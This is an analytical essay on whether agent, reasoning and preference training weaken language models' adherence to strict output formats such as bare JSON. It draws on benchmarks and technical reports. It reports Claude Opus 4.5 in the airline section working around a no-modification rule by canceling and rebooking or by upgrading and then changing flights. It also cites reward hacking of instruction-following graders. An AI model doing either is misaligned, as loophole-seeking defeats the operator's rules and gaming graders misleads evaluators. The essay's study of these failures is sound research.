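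The same training improved the formats that affected the reward. The released version was trained on mathematics, multiple-choice questions, office work with tools, and structured output that was checked for valid JSON and a match to a schema. Its strict IFEval score rose from 66.4 to 82.8 percent, and its IFBench score from 21.7 to 44.3. So agent training as part of a broader mixture of tasks can make a model better at following explicit constraints.

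Much of an apparent gain in mathematical ability can come from format. The grader looked for a final answer inside a box, a piece of mathematical markup. The model boxed its answers to 2,911 of 5,000 problems before reinforcement learning and 4,612 afterwards. The share of boxed answers that were correct rose only from 86.4 to 92.2 percent. Raj and colleagues calculate that the additional boxes account for 81 to 83 percent of the improvement in score.

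Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes two models for agentic coding, warns that a missing newline or trailing space in the prompt template can significantly degrade a model after reinforcement learning. Poolside therefore checks, after every generation step in training, that its production template would reproduce the conversation exactly. It also added 1.3 billion tokens of examples from third-party harnesses to its supervised training, and says this helped the models generalize, but gives no figures.

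A company that sells access to a model can match its own template in this way, but not every customer's tool schema. Customers with unusual schemas depend on how well the model generalizes.

### When compliance earns too little reward

Poolside also provides the most direct observation of agent training weakening instruction following. It reports that models tend to forget how to follow system messages during reinforcement learning unless their training includes explicit examples of doing so. A system message holds the developer's standing rules, such as which tools the model may use or what format its output must have. Poolside adds that when this happens, over half of agentic tasks earn zero reward because the model breaks a rule before any of its code is evaluated.

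A zero reward for breaking a rule doesn't always discourage the model from breaking it again. Poolside's algorithm, like GRPO, learns only from differences between attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task on which every attempt scores zero. An attempt that follows the rules but fails the coding tests also scores zero, so training doesn't favor it over one that breaks the rules.

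Suppose 40 percent of attempts follow the rules and a quarter of those also solve the task, so only 10 percent earn a reward. If the model makes eight attempts per task, there is a 43 percent chance that all of them score zero ($0.9^8 \approx 0.43$). Training therefore puts only weak pressure on the model to follow the rules in the tasks where it most needs that pressure.

This may explain why Poolside put its fix in the supervised stage, before reinforcement learning. It generated extra requirements to suit each coding task, added them to the system message, and had other models produce demonstrations that solved the task and met the requirements. A language model then split each system message into separate requirements and scored each one. Poolside tested the result on its own version of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, and found that the models met more of the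 requirements and solved more of the tasks. It published no figures for either improvement, or for how often the models broke rules before and after reinforcement learning.

Poolside calls the problem catastrophic forgetting, but its account is equally consistent with a change in the model's default behavior. Poolside does not say whether a more prominent instruction or a worked example would have made the model follow the format again.

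Poolside did use the reward to discourage malformed tool calls. An attempt that contains one scores −0.1, even if the code would have passed its tests and earned 1. Poolside says it applies this penalty only to the last turn, to suppress "formatting drift" without outweighing the reward for solving the task. By contrast, Ronacher suspects Anthropic of using a harness that tolerates malformed calls.

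Reinforcement learning can also make tool calls less reliable when a model's success depends on them. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) followed Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as it learned to solve mathematics problems with Python. Accuracy rose at first, then fell below that of a model without tools. The model kept calling the tool about as often, but a shrinking share of its calls ran successfully.

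The researchers traced part of the decline to how the algorithm, a version of GRPO for multi-step tasks, assigns credit. Every token in an attempt shares the advantage of the final answer, so a correct call in a failed attempt counts against the model. For one problem, the total credit for tool-call tokens is

$$C_{tool} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i m_i A_i = \frac{M\sigma}{N}\left(\bar{m}^+ - \bar{m}^-\right)$$

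$m_i$ is the number of tool-call tokens in attempt $i$, $A_i$ is its advantage, $N$ is the number of tokens the model generated in all attempts, and $M$ is the number of turns. $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards across turns, and $\bar{m}^+$ and $\bar{m}^-$ are the average numbers of tool-call tokens per turn in correct and incorrect attempts. The credit is negative whenever incorrect attempts contain more tool-call tokens per turn than correct ones.

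For example, a model might make three attempts at a problem, with 50 tokens in each tool call. Two attempts make one call, then answer correctly. The third makes three calls, then answers incorrectly. Half of the eight turns belong to correct attempts, so the advantage is +1 for correct attempts and −1 for the incorrect one. Tool calls in the correct attempts contribute $2 \times 50 = 100$ and those in the incorrect attempt $-3 \times 50 = -150$, for a total of −50 before division by $N$. On balance, training discourages the calls the model made, even though two of the three attempts succeeded.

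Retries make this worse. After an error, the models tended to call the tool again, and they did so more often in attempts that ended in a wrong answer. Developers want a model to repair a malformed call, but if the final answer is still wrong, training discourages the repair along with the mistake. This algorithm also gives longer attempts more weight, and in 73.6 percent of training batches, that weighting alone turned the total credit for tool calls from positive to negative.

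Part of the researchers' remedy is to keep the average credit for tool-call tokens from falling below zero. With it, tool calls stayed more reliable during training. But a call in this experiment can fail because of a bug in the Python code as well as a malformed request, so the decline in reliability is only indirect evidence about format.

### Small models and indirect measures

The best-controlled experiments used models with 3 or 7 billion parameters. Larger models may adapt better to an unfamiliar schema, because they seem to make more use of documentation. In the household tasks, switching from the sparse to the rich harness raised the score of the untrained Qwen2.5-7B by about 22 points and that of GPT-5 Mini, a more capable commercial model, by about 40. Evon and the Laguna models are larger, but their developers were trying to build good products and changed several parts of the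 training at once, so their results do not isolate the effect of agent training on format.

The tasks were also narrow. The household agents trained with one set of 13 tools for 500 steps, so they could easily have memorized a single schema. Commercial developers can train on a much wider range of tools, which should make models less tied to any one format, unless most of the examples come from a single harness, such as the company's own coding agent.

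The agent with 81 percent of its calls malformed still did fairly well, so success rates are a poor substitute for counts of format errors. A better experiment would test a model on the same unfamiliar schema before and after agent training and report the share of malformed calls each time. It would also need to rule out faults in the surrounding software. Poolside found that a parser it had adopted silently dropped text when several tokens arrived at once, which looked exactly as if the model had misused its special tokens. Some of Poolside's early attempts to compress its models also hurt performance on agentic coding more than on ordinary single-turn tests. A format error in a deployed model could therefore come from the parser or from compression.

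These studies mostly concern tool calls. None trained a model on agent tasks alone and then measured how often it added text to an answer that should have been bare JSON. The closest evidence is Evon's improvement on IFEval and IFBench, but its training also directly rewarded valid JSON.

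## Does training for long reasoning weaken format-following?

Training a model to reason at length about mathematics can make it worse at following format rules. The clearest losses come from supervised fine-tuning, while a 2026 study of reinforcement learning found no loss on average. When a model reasons just before answering, it tends to follow rules about exact wording and punctuation less reliably, but is better at following rules that require counting. This reasoning has no consistent effect on whether the model produces valid JSON.

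Developers train agent models both to use tools and to reason at length. A newer model usually differs from its predecessor in both respects, so tool training may not be the cause when an upgrade breaks a format. In Ronacher's tests, removing Claude's past reasoning from a session halved the rate of invented fields, which suggests that reasoning contributes to the problem.

### Mathematics problems with format rules

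Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) introduced MathIF in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*. The benchmark has 420 mathematics problems, from primary-school exercises to recent competition questions, each with one, two or three format constraints that a program can check. A prompt might require the whole solution to be in lowercase, or to end with exactly "Any other questions?". Under the strict score, an answer passes only if it meets every constraint, and the correctness of the mathematics does not affect the result.

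None of the 23 reasoning models did well. The best, Qwen3-14B, passed 50.71 percent of the problems, and the weakest, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, passed 7.62 percent. Larger models did not always score higher, as a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters scored lower than Qwen3-4B.

Low scores alone do not show that reasoning training did any harm. A better test is to compare reasoning models with the ordinary instruction-tuned models that their developers started from. Fu and colleagues did this for three pairs, using the strict IFEval score:

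| Original model | Score | Reasoning model made from it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 90.4 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 78.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 81.0 | s1-32B | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 80.0 | OlympicCoder-32B | 57.1 |

The losses were 12 to 23 points, in fairly large models that had followed instructions well. All three reasoning models were trained to reason by supervised fine-tuning alone, so the losses fit the 2025 findings that supervised fine-tuning damages other abilities more than reinforcement learning does.

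### Training on reasoning alone

Fu and colleagues also trained their own models on about 40,000 mathematics problems. For supervised fine-tuning, they used 18,000 correct solutions with long reasoning, generated by another model, QwQ-32B. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO and rewarded correct answers. The table shows the percentage of MathIF prompts on which each model met every constraint.

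| Starting model | Before training | SFT | SFT, then RL | RL alone | RL with format reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.00 | 7.86 | 7.86 | 9.52 | 10.95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.95 | 7.86 | 7.62 | 10.48 | 14.52 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.28 | 7.86 | 7.14 | 8.33 | 7.62 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.76 | 8.09 | 8.57 | 7.85 | 7.86 |

Without the format reward, all twelve trained models scored lower than they had before training, but only Qwen2.5-7B lost much. Its passes fell from 67 in 420 to 33 after supervised fine-tuning, a drop too large to be luck, and to 44 after reinforcement learning alone. No other model lost more than nine passes, which could easily happen by chance.

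The other three models' scores could not have fallen much. All four were base models, and a model that ignores every constraint will still meet some by accident, such as a ban on a word it was unlikely to use anyway. A score of 8 percent may be close to what such a model would get.

The format reward added 0.1 when the model used the special markers that separate its reasoning from its answer, regardless of whether it followed the user's constraints. Qwen2.5-7B still recovered most of its loss when trained with this reward. The markers may have kept the reasoning out of the final answer, since models that didn't use such markers tended to score lower in the main test than others of their size. Training may also have changed the model less, because it learned less mathematics with the reward, averaging 24.8 percent on five tests compared with 28.4 percent without it. The reward did not help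 either of the Qwen2.5-Math models.

Commercial developers usually continue training after the point where these experiments stopped. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a pipeline in which reinforcement learning for reasoning is followed by another round of supervised fine-tuning, which includes other kinds of data, and then a second round of reinforcement learning for helpfulness. The later stages could restore format-following that the earlier ones weakened, or weaken it themselves.

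### Longer reasoning and a reminder

If long reasoning is the problem, training a model to reason briefly should preserve more of its compliance. Fu and colleagues tested this by continuing reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with different limits on response length. Responses over the limit received no reward.

| Longest response in training | All constraints met | Average on mathematics tests |
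|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.14 | 36.13 |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.05 | 28.73 |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.43 | 36.32 |
| 4,000 tokens | 16.91 | 40.03 |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.29 | 39.82 |

The model trained with the shortest limit met the most constraints and was the worst at mathematics. The gap between the 1,000-token and 8,000-token versions is 20 prompts out of 420, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The share of individual constraints met fell more steadily as the limit rose, from 39.9 to 34.1 percent.

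Across the benchmark, compliance was also lower when models reasoned for longer. This is weaker evidence because harder problems require more reasoning and may also make rules harder to follow for other reasons. For example, Qwen3-32B met all the constraints on 73 percent of the primary-school problems but only 18 percent of those from AIME, a difficult math competition. To vary the length of reasoning without changing the problems, Fu and colleagues added the word "Wait" each time the small DeepSeek model was about to stop reasoning. The more often they did this, the fewer constraints the model met.

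The researchers suspected that long reasoning puts too much text between the constraint and the answer. So they let each model finish reasoning, added "Wait", and repeated the constraint just before the answer. Qwen3-32B's strict score rose from 43.81 to 59.29 percent, while its share of correct solutions fell from 70.00 to 63.81 percent.

The weights did not change, so Qwen3-32B, at least, still had the ability to follow the rules on many of the prompts it had been failing. The added "Wait" probably does not explain the gain, since that word alone made compliance worse in the small model.

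The reminder raised the small DeepSeek model's strict score by less, 4.5 points, and lowered its correctness by more, 9.3 points.

Developers can seldom use this remedy directly on a commercial model because they cannot insert text into its reasoning. They could ask the model to restate the contract before it answers, but models are poor at following instructions about their own reasoning. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models follow such instructions. GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.11 out of 1, and 0.27 after it was fine-tuned to follow them.

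### A partial reversal in 2026

In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) repeated the reinforcement learning part of the experiment and got a different result. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 math problems, rewarding only correct answers, and sampled 32 responses to each instruction-following prompt. The table shows the change from before training, in percentage points.

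| Model | Test | Average success | Prompts with at least one success in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | IFEval | +6.5 | −9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | IFBench | +3.2 | −6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | IFEval | +7.9 | −11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | IFBench | +1.6 | −3.7 |

Average compliance rose, although nothing in the training rewarded it. The number of prompts on which the model never succeeded also rose.

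Training that makes a model more consistent can raise its average success rate across formats while leaving it unable to produce some of them, even with many attempts. Suppose a model follows one format 50 percent of the time and another 10 percent of the time, for an average of 30 percent. In 32 attempts at each, it will almost certainly produce each format at least once ($1 - 0.9^{32} \approx 0.97$ for the rarer one). If training moves the first format to 100 percent and the second to zero, the average rises to 50 percent, but no number of retries will produce the second format.

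This complicates the test for a lost ability, which is to sample many outputs and see whether the right format ever appears. By that test, reasoning training did in practice remove some abilities on individual prompts, even though the average improved. An upgrade could therefore help a model follow most of a developer's schemas but make it almost never follow one of them unless the developer changes the prompt.

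Wei and colleagues also used part of MathIF to test a Qwen3-8B-Base model trained on mathematics. The share of responses that followed the constraints barely changed, from 25.0 to 25.3 percent, while correct solutions rose from 35.9 to 47.2 percent. The evidence that reinforcement learning alone weakens compliance therefore comes largely from Qwen2.5-7B, which Wei and colleagues did not train. Both of their results are uncertain because they trained each configuration only once.

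Their most relevant finding for strict output formats is that training especially changed how responses begin. They compared the probabilities that the original and trained models gave to each possible next token. On the instruction-following prompts, the difference was 24 to 32 times as large at the first token as in the body of the response. On competition problems, the most likely first word after mathematics training became "Alright" or "To", the start of a worked solution.

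A bare JSON object has to start with a brace, so a model that habitually opens with "Alright" would break a JSON-only requirement even if the rest of its output were perfect. If the model reasons in a separate block, the word would normally appear there and do no harm. Wei and colleagues did not test JSON, but they found that where the trained and original models differed most, the trained model's first choice was usually already among the original's top three. Training therefore mostly reordered existing options, which looks more like a changed default than a lost ability.

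### Reasoning just before the answer

Reasoning can also affect a model's output without further training. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking models to think step by step about an instruction before answering. On IFEval, 13 of 14 models did worse with this prompt than without it. Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2 to 59.0 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86.5 to 79.5, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 90.6 to 90.2.

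Part of the loss may come from the test prompt, which required the labels "THINK:" and "ANSWER:". This is an extra format requirement that a weak model could fail. Built-in reasoning, which doesn't need these labels, did less harm. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.2 with its thinking mode on, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3, compared with 85.2 for DeepSeek-V3, a related model without reasoning training.

Li and colleagues then read through the cases in which reasoning had changed the result. Reasoning often helped models produce valid JSON or use a rare letter the required number of times. It hurt when a model focused on the content and missed a simple rule, or added something meant to be helpful, such as a comment after an answer that was supposed to be only a quotation. For the email task, this suggests that reasoning may help with syntax and hurt exclusivity. Li and colleagues may have undercounted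 such additions because they used IFEval's loose score, which forgives an extra first or last line.

To explain the losses, they measured how much attention the models paid to the rules. Attention is the weight that a model gives each earlier token when it computes the next one. For the token at step $t$, their measure is

$$\bar{\alpha}^{(t)} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l}\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} a_j^{(l,t)}$$

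where $C$ is the set of prompt tokens that state the constraints, $a_j^{(l,t)}$ is the attention that layer $l$ gives to token $j$, and $L$ is the number of layers. In most cases, this average was lower while the model wrote its answer if it had reasoned first.

Some of that drop occurs because attention weights must add up to one. A model that spread them evenly would give each token 0.2 percent over 500 tokens, but only 0.04 percent over 2,500. It is more telling that attention fell further when reasoning led to a failure, though Li and colleagues show this comparison only for the small Qwen model.

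They found no meaningful link between the length of the reasoning and its effect on compliance, with correlations from −0.18 to 0.15 depending on the model and test. This conflicts with MathIF, but IFEval prompts need little working out, while Fu and colleagues used hard problems and sometimes forced a model to continue after it had tried to stop. Length may matter only when the reasoning is very long.

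### Which rules suffer

In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) ran a cleaner comparison, using models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. He gave the same weights the same prompts in both modes and scored only the final answer. Reasoning lowered the strict IFEval scores of five Qwen3 models by 0.55 to 3.52 points. Of four models in Tencent's Hunyuan family, three improved by up to 3.33 points with reasoning on and one stayed level.

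These small averages hide a lot of movement. In the Qwen3 models, 10 to 20 percent of prompts changed from pass to fail or the reverse. Senthil Kumar sorted IFEval's 25 types of constraint by how they had changed:

| Group | Examples | Change in Qwen3 with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Number of words, number of placeholders | +5.3 points |
| Precision | No commas, exact closing phrase, quotation marks around the answer | −8.5 points |
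| Neutral | Valid JSON, number of bullet points, forbidden words | +0.6 points |

The Qwen3 figures partly reflect how the constraint types were sorted, because a type went into the precision group only if reasoning had consistently lowered its score. The Hunyuan models are a fairer test because Senthil Kumar fixed the groups before applying them to that family. With reasoning, all four Hunyuan models improved on planning constraints by 11 to 20 points and got worse on precision constraints by 5 to 10.

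Longer answers explain much of the precision loss in Qwen3, because each extra sentence is another chance to use a comma. Among pairs of answers of similar length, the loss shrank to about 2 points. But that comparison leaves out the prompts where reasoning changed the length most, so it may understate the effect.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA report a contrary result in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*. Their model scored higher on IFBench with reasoning on, so they did its instruction-following training only in that mode. It reached 83.13 percent, but they do not give the score with reasoning off. The split between planning and precision could help explain the result, since many IFBench constraints require counting and planning. The model was also trained to use its reasoning to satisfy constraints, whereas the MathIF models' reasoning training covered only mathematics.

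A high score of this kind can also make a model look better than it is. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) showed that leading models can get full marks for answers with little content.

Results for newer models are just as mixed. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests exact operations on characters. Qwen3.6-27B did better with reasoning off when given one worked example, while turning reasoning on or off made almost no difference for Gemma 4 31B on the tasks it could do almost perfectly.

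### Consequences for JSON

Almost all of these tests concern style. MathIF's 15 constraints do not include a schema or even valid JSON, and IFEval's JSON constraint does not specify any fields. For that constraint, Senthil Kumar found no consistent effect across model sizes. So these tests provide no direct evidence that reasoning makes a model invent or misname fields. They better support the inference that reasoning makes a model add text outside the JSON, because "return only the JSON" resembles the precision constraints. Like a ban on commas, it is violated by a single addition.

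Turning reasoning off to protect a format can make answers less accurate. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured how much accuracy models lose on reasoning tasks when they must answer in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. With reasoning off and without constrained decoding, six open models lost between 0.9 and 6.6 points on average. Most of the loss disappeared when the model could reason first, or answer freely and convert the answer to the required format in a second call. Three recent commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost nothing on average even with reasoning off. For an open model on a difficult task, a developer may therefore get more correct answers by keeping reasoning on and removing stray text afterwards.

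Reasoning can also cause format failures by using up the tokens needed for the answer. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), 88.8 percent of DeepSeek-Reasoner's answers were invalid at the lowest effort setting, which allowed 2,000 tokens. In those cases, the model used all its tokens on reasoning and returned nothing. At the highest setting, none of its answers were invalid.

The output cap in the Structured Output Benchmark could have caused the same fault in any model whose reasoning Singh and colleagues could not switch off. A developer who sees empty or truncated outputs after upgrading a model should raise the token limit before blaming the model's training.

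## Does training to please human readers work against bare output?

Training on human preferences can teach a model to add content that readers like but that makes the output fail to parse. The evidence does not show that it usually does. Reward models, which predict what people prefer, have often scored long and heavily formatted answers too high, although several recent ones score them too low. In the best-documented training run, training on explicit constraints lowered preference scores, while later preference training hardly affected compliance with those constraints. OpenAI and Anthropic report that their newer models follow instructions more literally, which should make unrequested additions rarer.

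### One answer for two audiences

Suppose people compare two answers to Dana's email about the double charge. One is the bare JSON object. The other has one of these changes:

| Change | Why a person might prefer it | What a strict parser does |
|---|---|---|
| "Hi! I've sorted this ticket for you:" before the object | It is friendly | Fails at the first letter |
| A sentence after the object explaining the choice of `billing` | It lets the reader check the decision | Fails after the closing brace |
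| Markdown marks around the object | A chat window displays it neatly as code | Fails at the first backtick |
| "Which of the two payments should we refund?" instead of the object | It avoids a wrong guess | Finds no object at all |

Deployers have seen the last two in practice, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked clarifying questions and when GPT-4 used Markdown in 2023. Clarifying questions are the hardest to repair, because software can remove a greeting, an explanation or Markdown marks, but a response that asks a question instead contains no answer to extract.

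Annotators who read answers in a chat window never see the parser's error message. If they knew that a program would receive the output, they might well choose the bare object. So what a model learns from preference training depends on which requests the annotators saw and what they knew about them.

Developers sometimes want the extra text, too. In *Using GPT-5.5*, OpenAI recommends asking the model for a short opening message before long tasks that use tools, so that users see a response sooner. For output that must fit a schema, it recommends a separate feature, Structured Outputs.

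### How a mild preference becomes a habit

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, according to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026). It converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers response $A$ to response $B$:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If people choose the object with a greeting over the bare object 60 percent of the time, the reward model learns a score difference of $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. RLHF then maximizes the score minus a KL penalty with weight $\beta$. The best possible policy for that objective is

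$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of a greeting grow by a factor of $1.5^{10} \approx 58$. A model that started with 18 bare objects for every greeted one would end up with about three greeted objects for every bare one. A verifier that accepted both forms would have left the ratio at 18 bare objects to one greeted.

These numbers are invented, and real training stops short of the optimum, but they illustrate how a 60 percent majority among annotators can become a model's normal behavior. If 60 percent preferred the bare object instead, the same arithmetic would reduce greetings to less than one in a thousand. If the preference data contain few extraction requests, the reward model scores responses to them by what it learned from conversations.

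### Length and format bias in reward models

According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Singhal and colleagues found in 2023 that the responses annotators chose were disproportionately long. A reward model trained on such choices can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) extended the finding to formatting. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) cites that work as evidence that preference models widely favor lists, emojis and similar markers, and that alignment training easily amplifies the bias.

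*Debiasing Reward Models*, a 2026 paper, still tries to correct for biases related to response length, paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks, "as in 'Sure!'". The last is close to the failure in the email task, where "Sure!" before the object would break the requirement to output only the object.

The direction of the length bias now varies from one reward model to another. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark. For each primary-school mathematics problem in a set, a language model wrote a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a wordier version of the correct answer. The wordy versions averaged 477 words and the shorter ones 171. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whether the correct answer is short or wordy.

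None of the five did. The oldest, a 2023 model based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length but usually chose the correct answer when it was the wordy one, so it was evidently responding to length. Several newer models scored wordy answers lower, sometimes choosing a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. A model trained against one of these newer reward models would get less reward for padding its output.

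The length bias turned out to be fairly simple inside the reward model. Fein and colleagues averaged the model's internal representations of wordy answers and of short ones, and took the direction $p$ from one average to the other. They then removed that direction from the representation $h$ of each new answer before scoring it:

$$h_{null} = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

This narrowed the gaps without making the reward models less accurate. It worked less well for model-style sensitivity, a bias in which a reward model scores a response higher or lower because the response resembles a particular language model's writing.

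Fein and colleagues also found a bias against expressions of doubt, which could affect content rules. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6 percent on average. A reward model with this bias might also score an invented order number above `null` in the email task, but the study tested sentences, not JSON values.

Removing one bias can cause other problems. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes how correcting for one feature can shift training pressure to features that tend to accompany it, so a reward model that no longer favors length might still favor bold text. It also cites a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues in which two methods of reducing length bias lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted the longer answer.

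People also don't always choose the longer answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) draws on 140,000 human votes from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' responses. Its test includes only pairs in which the losing response was at least 1.3 times as long as the winner and had at least as much Markdown, so a reward model that favored length alone would get every pair wrong. Because the pairs were selected this way, they don't show how common such votes are, but they do show that people sometimes choose plainer answers.

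Replacing human preferences with a rubric, or written list of criteria, may not help either. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) in which responses also grew longer when models were trained with rubrics. Longer responses tended to meet more of the criteria that required something to be present, which carried 90.2 percent of the weight, but there was no such link for criteria that required something to be absent. "Return only the JSON" requires the absence of any other text, so a rubric like this would give it little weight.

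### A conflict in one direction

The developers of NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2, a model released in March 2026, had to decide whether to train for constraints or for preferences first. They trained the model in separate stages, which let them see how each one affected the others. After supervised fine-tuning, the first four stages were:

| Stage | What the model learned from | Approximate steps |
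|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Programs that checked explicit constraints, such as a word limit | 180 |
| Mixed tasks | Multiple-choice science questions (55%), tool use (30%), structured output (15%) | 70 |
| Distillation | Its own strongest earlier versions, one for each type of task | 40 to 50 |
| Human preferences | Another language model that compared pairs of responses | 30 |

Training on long documents, competitive programming and software engineering followed.

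Yang and colleagues give two reasons for training instruction following first. First, training on constraints could lower the model's scores on ArenaHard, a test of how well people would like its answers, but the later preference training had a "negligible impact" on instruction following, so they could push compliance as far as possible and improve the style afterwards. Second, the early stage produced a version that followed instructions very well, which they used as a teacher in the distillation stage.

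The results fit this account. The model scored 83.13 percent on IFBench after instruction-following training, and the finished model scored 82.9 percent on IFBench and 83.5 on ArenaHard. Nemotron-3-Nano, which NVIDIA built from the same pretrained model, scored 71.5 percent and 67.7. The right sequence of training can evidently raise both scores.

The asymmetry may come from how answers are scored. A program that counts words gives full marks to a clumsy answer of the right length, so nothing stops the model from sacrificing style to meet the limit. A preference judge considers the whole answer, and one that ignores a word limit in the prompt will often look worse, so preference training also rewards compliance to some extent.

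The training recipe also favored this result. The preference stage was about a sixth as long as the instruction-following stage and, unlike that stage, had a KL penalty. It also gave a bonus for concise, good-quality answers, which counteracts length bias.

In a different recipe, Yang and colleagues ran preference training both with and without reasoning. The model learned preferences slightly better but became much worse at following instructions, and they could not fully recover the loss. They also note that gains from preference training can come partly at the expense of instruction following in general. The one-way conflict is therefore a result of their final recipe, in which preference training used reasoning only. They do not report by how many points either kind of training lowered scores on the other.

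IFBench also does not test bare output. Its constraints are explicit and often elaborate, and a judge can immediately see whether an answer follows them. A greeting before a JSON object is a smaller fault, and a judge thinking of a human reader rather than a parser might not count it as a fault at all.

### Helping a customer around a rule

Helpfulness can also conflict with a fixed rule when the model never breaks it. Anthropic reports such a case in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which it released in November 2025. In a simulation called τ²-bench, the model worked as an airline's customer service agent. The airline's policy prohibited changes to basic economy bookings, and the test expected the agent to refuse them. Opus 4.5 sometimes found a way to give customers what they wanted:

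- It canceled the booking and made a new one with the desired dates, reasoning that this was not a modification.
- It upgraded the ticket to a higher cabin, which the policy allowed, and then changed the flights, because the ban no longer applied. It could then downgrade the ticket again.

Changing the flights while the ticket was still basic economy would have broken the rule. With the upgrade, each step followed the rule as written, but the result defeated its apparent purpose.

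A model can also follow an output contract to the letter and miss its purpose. If it adds a `suggested_reply` field to Dana's ticket, it breaks the schema, and the software can reject the object. If it instead writes "Customer reports a double charge, so please apologize and refund one payment today" as the summary, the object passes every automatic check, because the right field contains one sentence of the right type. But that sentence gives advice, and the company wanted only a summary.

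Anthropic found that the model stopped using the loopholes in the airline policy when the policy included its purpose, which was to prevent modifications by any route. The model could therefore still refuse. Anthropic advises companies to write down the outcome they want to prevent as well as the method.

Observers disagree about whether the behavior was a fault. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that it was aligned, provided nobody had told the model to follow the spirit of the rules, and that a good human agent would do the same. In the launch announcement he quotes, Anthropic praised the upgrade as creative problem solving but added that in other contexts a clever path around a constraint could count as gaming the rules. For a company that relies on an exact output, it usually does count as gaming the rules.

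The test scores show how much the grader affects the results. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 both scored about 70 percent on the original airline tasks. After Anthropic corrected them, Opus 4.5 scored 87.8 percent and Sonnet 4.5 77.4 percent. The corrections fixed other errors as well as the loopholes, so the loopholes account for only part of the difference.

The case is weak evidence about the effects of preference training, because Anthropic did not trace the behavior to any stage of training. Anthropic thought the behavior came from empathy, since the model's reasoning included remarks such as "This is heartbreaking" about a customer whose relative had died.

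### Models that read instructions more literally

If training to please readers were steadily making models freer with their instructions, developers should be warning customers about it. Their guides mostly warn of the opposite:

- In April 2025, OpenAI explained in *Using GPT-4.1* that it had trained the model to follow instructions more literally than earlier ones, which "tended to more liberally infer intent". OpenAI had also trained it specifically to keep to the formats used for code edits.
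- On April 16, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.7 takes instructions literally where earlier models read them loosely or skipped parts. It told users to adjust their prompts and harnesses.
- Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5* describes a model that does not infer requests the user didn't make, and recommends it for structured extraction. Anthropic dated the model's system card June 30, 2026.
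- OpenAI's undated guide to GPT-5.5 likewise describes its reading of prompts as literal and thorough.

A model that follows instructions more literally can appear to perform worse. According to Anthropic, if a code review prompt asks only for serious problems, Sonnet 5 may find as many bugs as an older model but report fewer of them. It also does not automatically apply an instruction about one item to the next. If a company sent ten support emails in one request and asked for "the email" as JSON, a literal model might convert only the first.

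People may not like the result, which would fit the conflict Yang and colleagues found. The Product Compass, a newsletter, reports that Arena voters rated Opus 4.6 above the more literal Opus 4.7 for instruction following. It links Opus 4.7's losses to vague prompts, where a voter might reward a good guess at what the user meant.

The developers' statements are limited evidence, because the developers sell the models and their guides to Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 include no measurements of literalness. Claude's IFBench scores barely changed between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic also still expects Claude to add some extra text, since its *Prompting best practices* suggests telling Claude to answer without phrases such as "Here is..." and removing any introduction that gets through. People building on Claude could once prevent introductions more reliably by writing the opening brace of its answer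 themselves, but models from Claude 4.6 onward reject such requests.

Models also still ask clarifying questions. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* describes GPT-6.2 Astra as more concise than earlier models, but warns that it may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. For software that expects an object, a proposal is as bad as a clarifying question.

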